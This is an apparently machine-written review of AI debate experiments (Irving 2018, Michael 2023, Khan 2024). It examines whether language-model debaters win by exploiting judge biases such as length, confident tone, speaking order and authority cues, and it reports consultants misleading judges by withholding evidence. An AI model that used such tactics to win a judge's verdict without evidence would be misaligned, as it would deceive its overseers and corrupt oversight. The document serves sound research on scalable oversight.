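# Evidence on whether language-model debaters win by exploiting judge biases

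## Debate experiments and the judge biases at issue

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat models, has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to get high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, this training rewards sounding true. Debate adds an opponent that can win by pointing out errors.

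How much debate helps depends on the judge. A judge who favors longer or more confident speeches can pick a winner for reasons unrelated to the answer. Since 2023, researchers have run enough debate experiments to look for this bias, though they designed many of them to measure whether debate makes judges more accurate.

### The proposal and its premise

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a training game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the system can answer questions directly, without a debate.

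Their everyday example is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to decide, without surveying every destination.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. If she is lying about the total, she must also be lying about the lower or upper half of the range, and Bob says which. She then gives counts for each half of that range, Bob picks again, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems in the class NP, while a judge of perfectly played debates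 could settle anything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the most successful debating strategies must be those that leave judges well informed, rather than those that trick them, confuse them or drag the debate out. The original 2018 proof assumed an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of computing steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. These protocols reduce the computation required but do not address judge biases, such as a preference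 for long speeches.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this second kind of problem in their 2018 paper. They hoped that for well-trained debaters, being convincing would mean finding subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship". They also worried that people judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, and conceded that training a superhuman system to convince people sounds a lot like training it to deceive them.

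Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, using handwritten digits. Two game-playing programs saw an image that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. The dishonest program still won most often where the judge had a systematic weakness. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on two digits, with 5s easily passed off as 8s and 4s as 9s. The researchers suspect that the rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program could not show the blank spot that rules out an 8.

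### What goes into an experiment

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose what to argue, and both may defend the same answer. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. When the debater assigned the wrong answer wins, researchers can examine why. In this setup, judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Persuasiveness is how often a debater gets the judge to pick its assigned answer, correct or not.

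An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the simplest baseline, the judge answers without reading any arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the same judge answers before and after the debate.

The other common baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single advisor argues to the judge unopposed, with a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They intended it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a person hears from one expert whom they can't trust and whose claims they can't check. They gave the consultant twice the space of a debater to keep the amount of text comparable. Debate's lead over consultancy needs some discounting because, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight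 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a baseline whose advisor is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat. They note that doing better than the judge alone would be stronger evidence.

Experimenters also have to give the debaters some advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", which creates an information gap in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories so that general knowledge would not help, and in 91% of their debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Debaters in these experiments can usually show the judge short quotations that the software marks as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, consider these verified quotations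 essential, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

In experiments with a capability gap, the debaters are stronger models than the judge, but all of them see the same information. Kenton and colleagues set up such tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge because they expect future systems to outdo people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. The size of this gap is harder to establish than when information is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues rely on benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

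The two gaps probably make judges vulnerable to bias in different ways. A judge who cannot see the text depends entirely on what the debaters choose to show, but it can rely on the verified quotations. A judge facing a capability gap can check some steps itself and may already know the answer. When it can't follow the reasoning, it may have to judge mostly by how the reasoning sounds.

### Four biases

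Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an argument because of its place in the order. For example, a judge might pick the first of two speeches, then again pick whichever comes first when the order is reversed. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that language models are "susceptible to inconsequential features such as which debater had the last word".

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer arguments when the extra length adds no evidence. For example, a debater might gain votes by repeating a point in other words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for this with a "repetitive list" attack, which pads an answer with repetition and succeeds if the judge prefers the padded version. The definition excludes length that adds evidence because longer arguments are often better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the two cases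 separately. When the longer answer added only filler, three of the five judge models preferred it, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five correctly preferred the complete version. Both the size and the direction of the bias therefore have to be measured for each judge.

Confidence bias is a tendency to favour assertive wording regardless of the evidence behind it. A judge with this bias prefers "the letter proves he knew" to "the letter suggests he knew", even when both debaters are quoting the same letter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made the phrasing of one candidate answer more assertive and found that, with an ordinary judging prompt, the outcome probability moved by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*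 (2025), human participants in every language tested also relied too heavily on answers that contained strong markers of certainty. Khan and colleagues report "overconfidence" in judges too, but they mean that the judge is too sure of its own verdicts.

Authority bias is a tendency to accept a claim because of its source, its citations or its expert-sounding language. For example, a debater might write "as leading historians agree" without naming any, and the judge treats the point as settled. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, mentions books, websites and famous people as typical triggers. Jargon can have a similar effect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, treat it as a separate bias, in which judges mistake technical or legalistic wording for rigour when it adds no information.

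*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases beyond these four, including a tendency to favor majority opinion and a failure to notice logical fallacies.

### When a win counts as exploitation

A debater exploits a judge's bias when it wins through a feature that influences the verdict but carries no evidence about the correct answer. Researchers can test for this by changing only the presentation while keeping the evidence fixed. If the verdict changes, the presentation decided it.

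A debater can exploit a judge's bias without intending to. A model may write long speeches merely because earlier training rewarded length, and it will win as many verdicts from a judge that favors length as a model that exploits the bias deliberately. Judge hacking, a term Carro and colleagues also use, occurs when training or selection teaches debaters to win through the judge's systematic errors.

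Honest persuasion also changes verdicts, but by changing what the judge knows. A debater who finds a more telling quotation, or shows that the opponent's quotation comes from a different scene, has supplied evidence, which debate is supposed to reward.

The boundary is blurry in places. A confident tone would be fair evidence if debaters sounded surer when they were right. This is hard to rely on when sides are assigned, because the debater with the wrong answer is instructed to win and can sound just as sure without penalty. Leaving out an awkward paragraph is misleading, but it falls outside the definition because it changes the evidence the judge sees, and the opponent can respond by quoting the paragraph. Tone and length are harder to answer. The 2018 premise is about lies and refuting them, but a long, confident speech made up of accurate sentences contains no lie to refute. An opponent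 can object to padding or bluster, but the judge then has to resist an influence it may not notice.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a judge can be both accurate and exploitable. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct verdict divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds of L correspond to an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^−L), so zero means 50% accuracy. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1.0 when neither side uses a biasing feature, such as padding. They rise by 0.8 if only the correct side uses it and fall by 0.8 if only the wrong side does.

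| Who uses the feature | Log-odds of a correct verdict | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1.0 | 73% |
| Only the correct side | 1.8 | 86% |
| Only the wrong side | 0.2 | 55% |
| Both sides | 1.0 | 73% |

If the feature appears equally often on the correct side alone and on the wrong side alone, average accuracy is 70%. That is less than three points below the 73% of clean debates, but the chance of a correct verdict on any one question differs by 31 points depending on which side did the padding. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need more than 4,000 verdicts per condition to reliably detect the drop in average accuracy, but only about thirty per condition to detect the 31-point difference.

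With the same numbers, if a debater that pads faces one that doesn't, and each holds the correct answer half the time, the padder wins 86% of its debates when it is right and 45% when it is wrong, or 65% overall. Any process that selects debaters for winning will therefore favour padding. When both sides pad, the effect cancels and accuracy returns to 73%, the same as when neither does. This can also happen in experiments where copies of one model argue against each other, since both copies tend to have the same habits. Position bias is an exception, because only one debater can speak last.

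The effects of real features may not simply add together. For example, padding in both speeches might make the evidence harder to find and so lower accuracy. Still, Liu and colleagues fitted a model of the same form to human verdicts, with each feature coded by which speaker had it. They report half the difference between the two cases in which only one speaker has the feature, so the swing in this example would be about 15 points on their scale.

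### Ranking the evidence

Overall accuracy is the weakest evidence about exploitation, for the reason given in the table. It can show that debate beats a judge working alone, but almost nothing about why particular arguments won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that a debater who wins a correct verdict with accurate claims can still choose which claims to present, in what order and with what framing, so different arguments can lead to the same correct verdict.

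Separate win rates for the correct and incorrect sides are a somewhat better measure. Khan and colleagues compute two Elo ratings for each debater, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. If selection for persuasiveness raises the first rating more than the second, the added skill favors the correct answer, while a larger rise in the second is a bad sign. Neither result rules out a bias that both sides exploit equally, because the correct side would keep its advantage and the bias wouldn't show in the ratings.

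Swapping the order of the speeches comes closer to showing cause. The words stay the same, so if the verdict consistently flips with the order, position caused the flip. Averaging over both orders evens out the advantage and gives a fairer accuracy figure, but readers can tell how biased the judge was only if the experimenters report the flips separately. Fixing the length of the speeches is a weaker control. It stops a debater from winning by sheer volume, but it doesn't show how much extra length would have swayed the judge, and it may cut off an argument that needed more room.

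Controlled changes of style apply the definition directly. The experimenter rewrites one side's speech to be more assertive or more technical, leaves the facts and the opponent's speeches unchanged, and compares verdicts. Liu and colleagues do this to the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being correct. Because the experimenter supplies the style, a positive result shows that it can sway a judge, but not whether debaters would use it on their own. A rewrite may also add a new reason while changing the tone.

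The best evidence that debaters learn to beat the judge is reward that rises during training while accuracy falls. Getting this evidence requires questions whose correct answers the experimenters know but keep out of the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tracks how well the judge's verdicts agree with the correct answers as training goes on. If agreement declines while the model collects more reward, the model is gaining reward from the judge's errors. The curves don't show what kind of error the judge is making. It might be favoring longer speeches, or it might be missing a wrong step in an otherwise sensible derivation, which is a failure of competence and only loosely a bias. Telling these apart requires measuring the feature itself, such as whether speeches grow longer as debaters win more, and preferably repeating the experiment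 with that feature controlled.

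## Human judges with human and GPT-4 debaters (Michael et al., 2023)

The first tests of debate on reading-comprehension questions about long stories found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, a written argument for each of two answers, and short supporting excerpts. The workers were most accurate when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

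Michael and colleagues suspected that these judges had paid little attention to the arguments because they could skim the story instead. The format also allowed only one rebuttal, so a false claim in the last speech went unanswered. In their own study, they hid the story from the judge and let each debate run until the judge had heard enough to decide.

### The hidden story and the scoring rule

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a public dataset of multiple-choice questions about English texts that average around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). People who had read the whole text wrote and checked the questions, and annotators with limited time could answer only half of them. Michael and colleagues kept the hardest questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and everyone got right with unlimited time. They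 also dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that careful readers had found most tempting.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a full round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge saw each round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which answer was wrong. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, demand a particular quotation or tell a debater what still needed proof. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

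The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, while one who is 99% sure scores −0.01 or −6.64. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. At 90% confidence, another round is worth the penalty if the judge expects it to raise their confidence by two percentage points. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

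Nineteen people took part: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. They served as both debaters and judges, learned the correct answer after every session, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They were probably harder to fool than the raters who usually label data for AI companies. Their skill still varied, and the two best judges judged all 36 of their human debates correctly.

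### Accuracy, calibration and length

Michael and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with human experts, then repeated both with GPT-4 in the expert's role. People judged all of them.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rough 95% interval | Calibration error | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 79–90% | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% | 0.17 | 4.0 |
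| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% | 0.17 | 4.2 |

The intervals reflect only the sample sizes and treat sessions as independent, although many shared a story, a question or a judge. With human experts, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). A rough interval for the lead is about zero to 21 points. The timing may also have helped debate. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023, developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, so the participants had more practice with human debates than with the other setups.

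Calibration error is the average gap between how sure judges said they were and how often they were right. It was lowest in human debates, but in every setting judges were overconfident when they were most sure. When they were at least 95% sure in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

This overconfidence lowered judges' scores, which averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other settings. In those other settings, judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds lowered scores by at most about 0.2. In GPT-4 debates, judges picked the correct answer 78% of the time, but their probabilities were on average no more informative at the end than at the beginning, because a few confident mistakes cancelled out the gains from many correct verdicts.

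Michael and colleagues describe human debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. Debaters wrote more per round than consultants, about 1,320 characters against 1,000, so debates contained only about 11% less text. They used about 39% less quoted material.

### The mistaken verdicts

The researchers went through every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. These were the main causes:

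| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Debaters did not answer each other | 5 | 0 |
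| Judge decided on superficial behavior | 3 | 2 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 2 | 2 |

Missing evidence is the largest problem in both consultancy and debate, for different reasons. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage, but in the 11 cases the opponent had good material and didn't use it.

Michael and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wants them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In the human debate, the dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favors any disturbance near the United States. The honest side quoted a later scene in which he plants an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, in a stolen car.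 The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same quote about disturbances. When the judge asked what the other side would cite, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. After eleven rounds, the judge settled on the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The consultant won by withholding evidence, which does not meet the definition of exploiting a bias.

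The list does include persuasive dishonesty, since in seven debates the dishonest side won partly by appealing to an intuition the judge already had. The tags closest to the biases in question, superficial behavior and rhetoric, apply to at most five of the 24 mistaken debates and four of the 25 mistaken consultancies. If those tags are right, presentation contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all human debates.

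That is probably an underestimate. The four researchers who tagged the mistakes had also debated and judged in the experiment, and they knew the correct answers. A judge who "missed a clear argument" may have missed it because the other speech sounded better. The tags also leave out correct verdicts that turned partly on style. One of the randomly sampled transcripts may contain such a verdict. The debater with the wrong answer had run out of arguments and asked for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy, adding emojis to the request. The judge ended the debate at 99% for the correct answer, remarking that "even if B's the honest debater the emojis' are annoying me". The evidence already favored that answer, and the judge had put it at 75% a round earlier. It is unclear how much of the 24-point increase came from the emojis.

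### Why GPT-4 gave a different result

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate did no better than consultancy. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. In debates, it quoted 127 characters of new material per round, while people quoted 362. About 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, despite instructions not to, compared with 3% for human debaters. On a five-point scale for engaging with the opponent's arguments, judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 and people at 2.5.

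In the GPT-4 debate about Pashkov, both debaters repeatedly relied on the line about disturbances. The debater defending the wrong answer even quoted the invoice in the stolen car, which was the other side's best evidence. The judge gave up, assigning 65% probability to the correct answer and calling the exchange "circular at this point".

An opponent helps the judge little when a consultant already lies badly. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Even with only about 40 to 50 such sessions for each type of consultant, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie is a strong clue, whereas a judge who catches no lie may still doubt an honest consultant. But with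 about 38 sessions of each kind, the 13-point gap could be noise.

Judges had also learned to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or discuss the other answer, which often led it to reveal the truth. The researchers attribute some of this to its training as a helpful and honest assistant, and acknowledge they may not have worked hard enough on the prompt. The prompt also discouraged some habits that might exploit a judge, by telling GPT-4 to be concise, use a casual tone and not waste words trying to sound smart.

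The 13% is therefore a low estimate of how well GPT-4 could mislead people in the summer of 2023, and a poor guide to later models. A few months later, Khan and colleagues selected model debaters for persuasiveness on the same dataset and found that human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate.

Michael and colleagues also argue from the four settings that as experts improve from GPT-4 to skilled humans, debate becomes more accurate (78% to 84%) and consultancy less accurate (80% to 74%). If this held in general, more persuasive debaters would leave judges better informed, which would be very good news for debate. But neither six-point change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

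### Style, order and the size of the sample

The experiment did not vary the style of a speech while keeping its evidence fixed, and it limited speech length without testing the effect of length. After the opening statements, debater A always spoke before debater B. Random assignment kept this order from favoring the correct side on average, but the published accuracy figures don't separate debates where debater A was correct from those where debater B was.

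The closest measurement for length comes from the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, even though arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones. At that rate, an 80-word argument would gain about five points over a 40-word one. Some of that gain may have been deserved, because the writers chose the lengths and longer arguments may also have been better. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, several judges said they had picked the option with the more detailed answers. Judges in both studies had some access to the story. Judges with no access might rely more on length, or be more suspicious of it.

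Michael and colleagues did not test debate against strong prior views, and they say there may be successful dishonest strategies that their debaters never discovered. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back at this work, Michael (2024) adds the caveat that the study relied on a single domain.

The GPT-4 results are the most relevant to whether language models exploit judges, but they rest on the least data. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, judge accuracy in debate could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points higher than in consultancy to about 15 points lower. Judges got roughly 19 of the GPT-4 debates wrong, but the researchers tagged the causes of judges' errors only in the sessions with human debaters. Tagging those 19 would have given only a loose estimate of how often style caused the error. If style had decided five of them, the true share could plausibly be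 anywhere from 12% to 49%.

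## Debaters selected for persuasiveness (Khan et al., 2024)

GPT-4 debated too poorly in Michael and colleagues' experiment to show what a persuasive model does to a judge. Khan and colleagues kept the hidden science fiction stories and the assigned answers, but tried to make the debaters better at winning without training them. Each debater wrote several versions of a speech, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. If speeches can exploit judges' biases, this procedure should find some that do.

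### How selection worked

Debates lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote their speeches for a round at the same time, and the judge read the whole transcript at the end. The debaters' instructions were to make a case for their answer in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and reply to the opponent's attack in the third. Each debater first planned its speech in a private scratchpad.

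The main method was best-of-N sampling. The debater wrote N speeches (up to 32), and a preference model scored each one. The preference model was usually GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Like the judge, it had no access to the story, and its prompt closely followed the judge's. It was given each candidate speech alongside a placeholder for the opponent's: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The score was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the debater's answer, and the highest-scoring speech went into the debate.

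Khan and colleagues print two candidate speeches from a debate about whether a story's narrator regards a man named Gorb as a hero. One scored −0.00015, a probability of 99.98%, and the other −0.048, or about 95%. Both easily beat the placeholder used in place of an opponent's speech, so small differences in an already lopsided verdict decide which speech the judge sees. The preference model scores each candidate without the real opponent's reply. This favors speeches that sound convincing unopposed, so it could easily have made judges less accurate.

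Best-of-N selection applies fairly mild pressure because it can only choose among speeches the model already writes. A trick that appears in one speech in a thousand has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, whereas training could make it common.

The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote up to 16 comments on a speech, a preference model chose the most helpful comment, and the debater revised the speech. This raised win rates less than best-of-N did. It also led more debaters with wrong answers to concede, because the critic's comments sometimes called for evidence those debaters couldn't supply.

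### Checking the quotations

A simple program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. The first version of the prompt told judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges trusted both kinds equally. The researchers tested a stricter version by changing only the marks in debates on 150 questions. With this version, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the right side's were.

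The program highlights a quotation if its words occur in the story, but doesn't check who says them. In one debate with a human judge, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. The debater with the wrong answer quoted a line about scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists and claimed that Paul says it, though another character does. The opponent pointed this out but never quoted enough of the scene to prove it. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the highlighting made the debater's claim about the speaker seem trustworthy, which comes close to authority bias.

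### Tournaments and Elo ratings

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament. The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two of Anthropic's Claude models, with different amounts of selection. The tournament had 40 matches between debaters with similar records, and each match covered 291 questions. The debaters swapped answers so neither benefited from having the easier side.

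The researchers summarized the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Khan et al. chose the ratings whose predictions came closest to the actual win rates, with the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection set to zero. Across all the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60, both with best-of-16. This 201-point difference gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)), or 76%, against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

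The separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers use the same formula. When a debater faces a copy of itself, judge accuracy should be about 1/(1 + 10^(−G/400)), where G is the debater's rating on the correct side minus its rating on the wrong side. Accuracy is 76% when G is 200 and 50% when G is zero. If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, the debater beats other debaters more often, but judge accuracy in debates between its copies doesn't change.

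### Accuracy as persuasiveness rises

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for every debater and consultant. The model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | With access to the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The human figures come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% baseline comes from a later batch of 24 other questions, and Khan et al. inferred the 89% figure from the people who annotated the original dataset. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was clear when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) but only just significant when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

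The central results come from debates with model judges, where debaters with higher overall persuasiveness ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. When copies of each debater argued against each other on 400 new questions, the more persuasive debaters also led GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judges to more accurate verdicts. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N selection did, so part of the trend comes from comparing models that read better with models that read worse. But accuracy also rose with best-of-N selection when the comparison was limited to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

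In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, partly for an arithmetic reason. If consultants win a share c of the time when they are right and w when they are wrong, accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. Once c is close to 100%, consultants can become more persuasive only by raising w, which lowers accuracy. Khan and colleagues say their models already argued well for correct answers, and suggest that selection let the models explore deceptive ways to argue for wrong ones. Selection still made the case for wrong answers more convincing when nobody argued back.

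The evidence that the trend extends to human judges is weaker. The researchers had people judge debates between copies of Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 79, and between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, which is consistent with the trend. But it was almost the same for the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings differ by more than twice as much as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. People and models are apparently persuaded by different things.

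### Length

Early on, debaters using critique-and-refinement gave longer speeches and won more debates, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the speeches were better or only longer. They ran a small tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each debated with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per speech. Ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge rose markedly with length.

Khan and colleagues call this verbosity bias and say that judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse. However, a 300-word speech also has room for more quotations and replies. The tournament did not include speeches padded with filler, so its results don't show how much of the advantage came from length alone. The researchers acknowledge that this bias is hard to separate from argument quality.

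Khan et al. limited the length of speeches. Debaters aimed for 100 words, and the researchers discarded speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every speech, and if too few met the limits, they truncated the long ones. Consultants could write up to 300 words per speech, so debate and consultancy transcripts had the same maximum of 900 words. The limit also stopped selection from favoring ever longer speeches, which was a real risk because critics in a later reinforcement learning experiment grew verbose.

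The length limits still allowed one speech to be twice as long as another, but length probably doesn't explain the rankings. Speeches revised through critique-and-refinement tended to be longer than the others, yet best-of-N produced stronger debaters.

The researchers also varied speech length for human judges, comparing speeches of 80–110 words with speeches of 300–350. In this and every other experiment they ran with people, judges were 86% to 92% accurate in debates with GPT-4 models. But the two sides in a debate always had the same word range, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person would favor the longer of two speeches.

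### Order and the choice of judge

The debaters never referred to themselves as A or B, so the researchers could swap their positions in a finished transcript and have the model judge read it again. They averaged the two verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most sensitive to order, while GPT-4-Turbo was not very sensitive, about the same as human judges. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence did not reliably indicate when order had affected its verdict. It was still more than 98% sure in what appears to be a quarter of the cases where it reversed its verdict.

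Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged the tournament transcripts, so the results can show how much a win depended on the judge. The figures below are the win rates of the first debater in each pair.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 against GPT-3.5-Turbo without selection | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 | 82% | 75% | 70% |

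In the first match, both debaters are the same model, so the win rates above 50% come from selection. GPT-4-Turbo chose the speeches, and it also gave the selected debater the largest advantage when it was the judge. But Claude 2.1 gave that debater most of this advantage, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it about half, so selection didn't work only by exploiting biases specific to GPT-4-Turbo. It could still have exploited a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for a certain tone.

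The study provides little evidence about the effect of tone. The researchers prompted every debater to "maintain a scholarly yet assertive tone", whichever answer it defended, and did not test other tones. This probably kept the two sides similar in style, so any confidence bias in the judges would have had little effect on the results.

### Whether persuasion tracked the truth

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that a tactic which works equally well for true and false answers should not make judges more accurate. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found must therefore come from something that helps the correct side more. Quotations are the obvious candidate, because stronger debaters quoted longer passages and selection increased the number of verified quotations for every underlying model.

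Cheap tactics could still have been at work, because both debaters went through the same selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unselected debater has a rating of 50 on the correct side and −50 on the wrong side, and that selection raises these to 150 and 0. The Elo formula then gives these accuracies:

| Who goes through selection | Rating gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 | 64% |
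| Both sides | 150 | 70% |
| Only the wrong side | 50 | 57% |

Judge accuracy rises when both debaters improve, even though selection also makes arguments for the wrong answer more persuasive. The judge in this example does worse when a skilled dishonest debater faces an average honest one. The published match results can't show how often this happened, because each win rate averages over the matches where a debater argued for the correct answer and those where it argued for the wrong one.

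There is some direct evidence against judge hacking. If selection mainly favored speeches that exploited GPT-4-Turbo's weaknesses, accuracy should have been lowest when GPT-4-Turbo chose the ones it would later judge. Instead, accuracy was lower when GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, chose them. This evidence is not decisive, because GPT-4-Base had such a strong position bias that it may just have been bad at choosing, and the researchers did not measure how persuasive its picks were.

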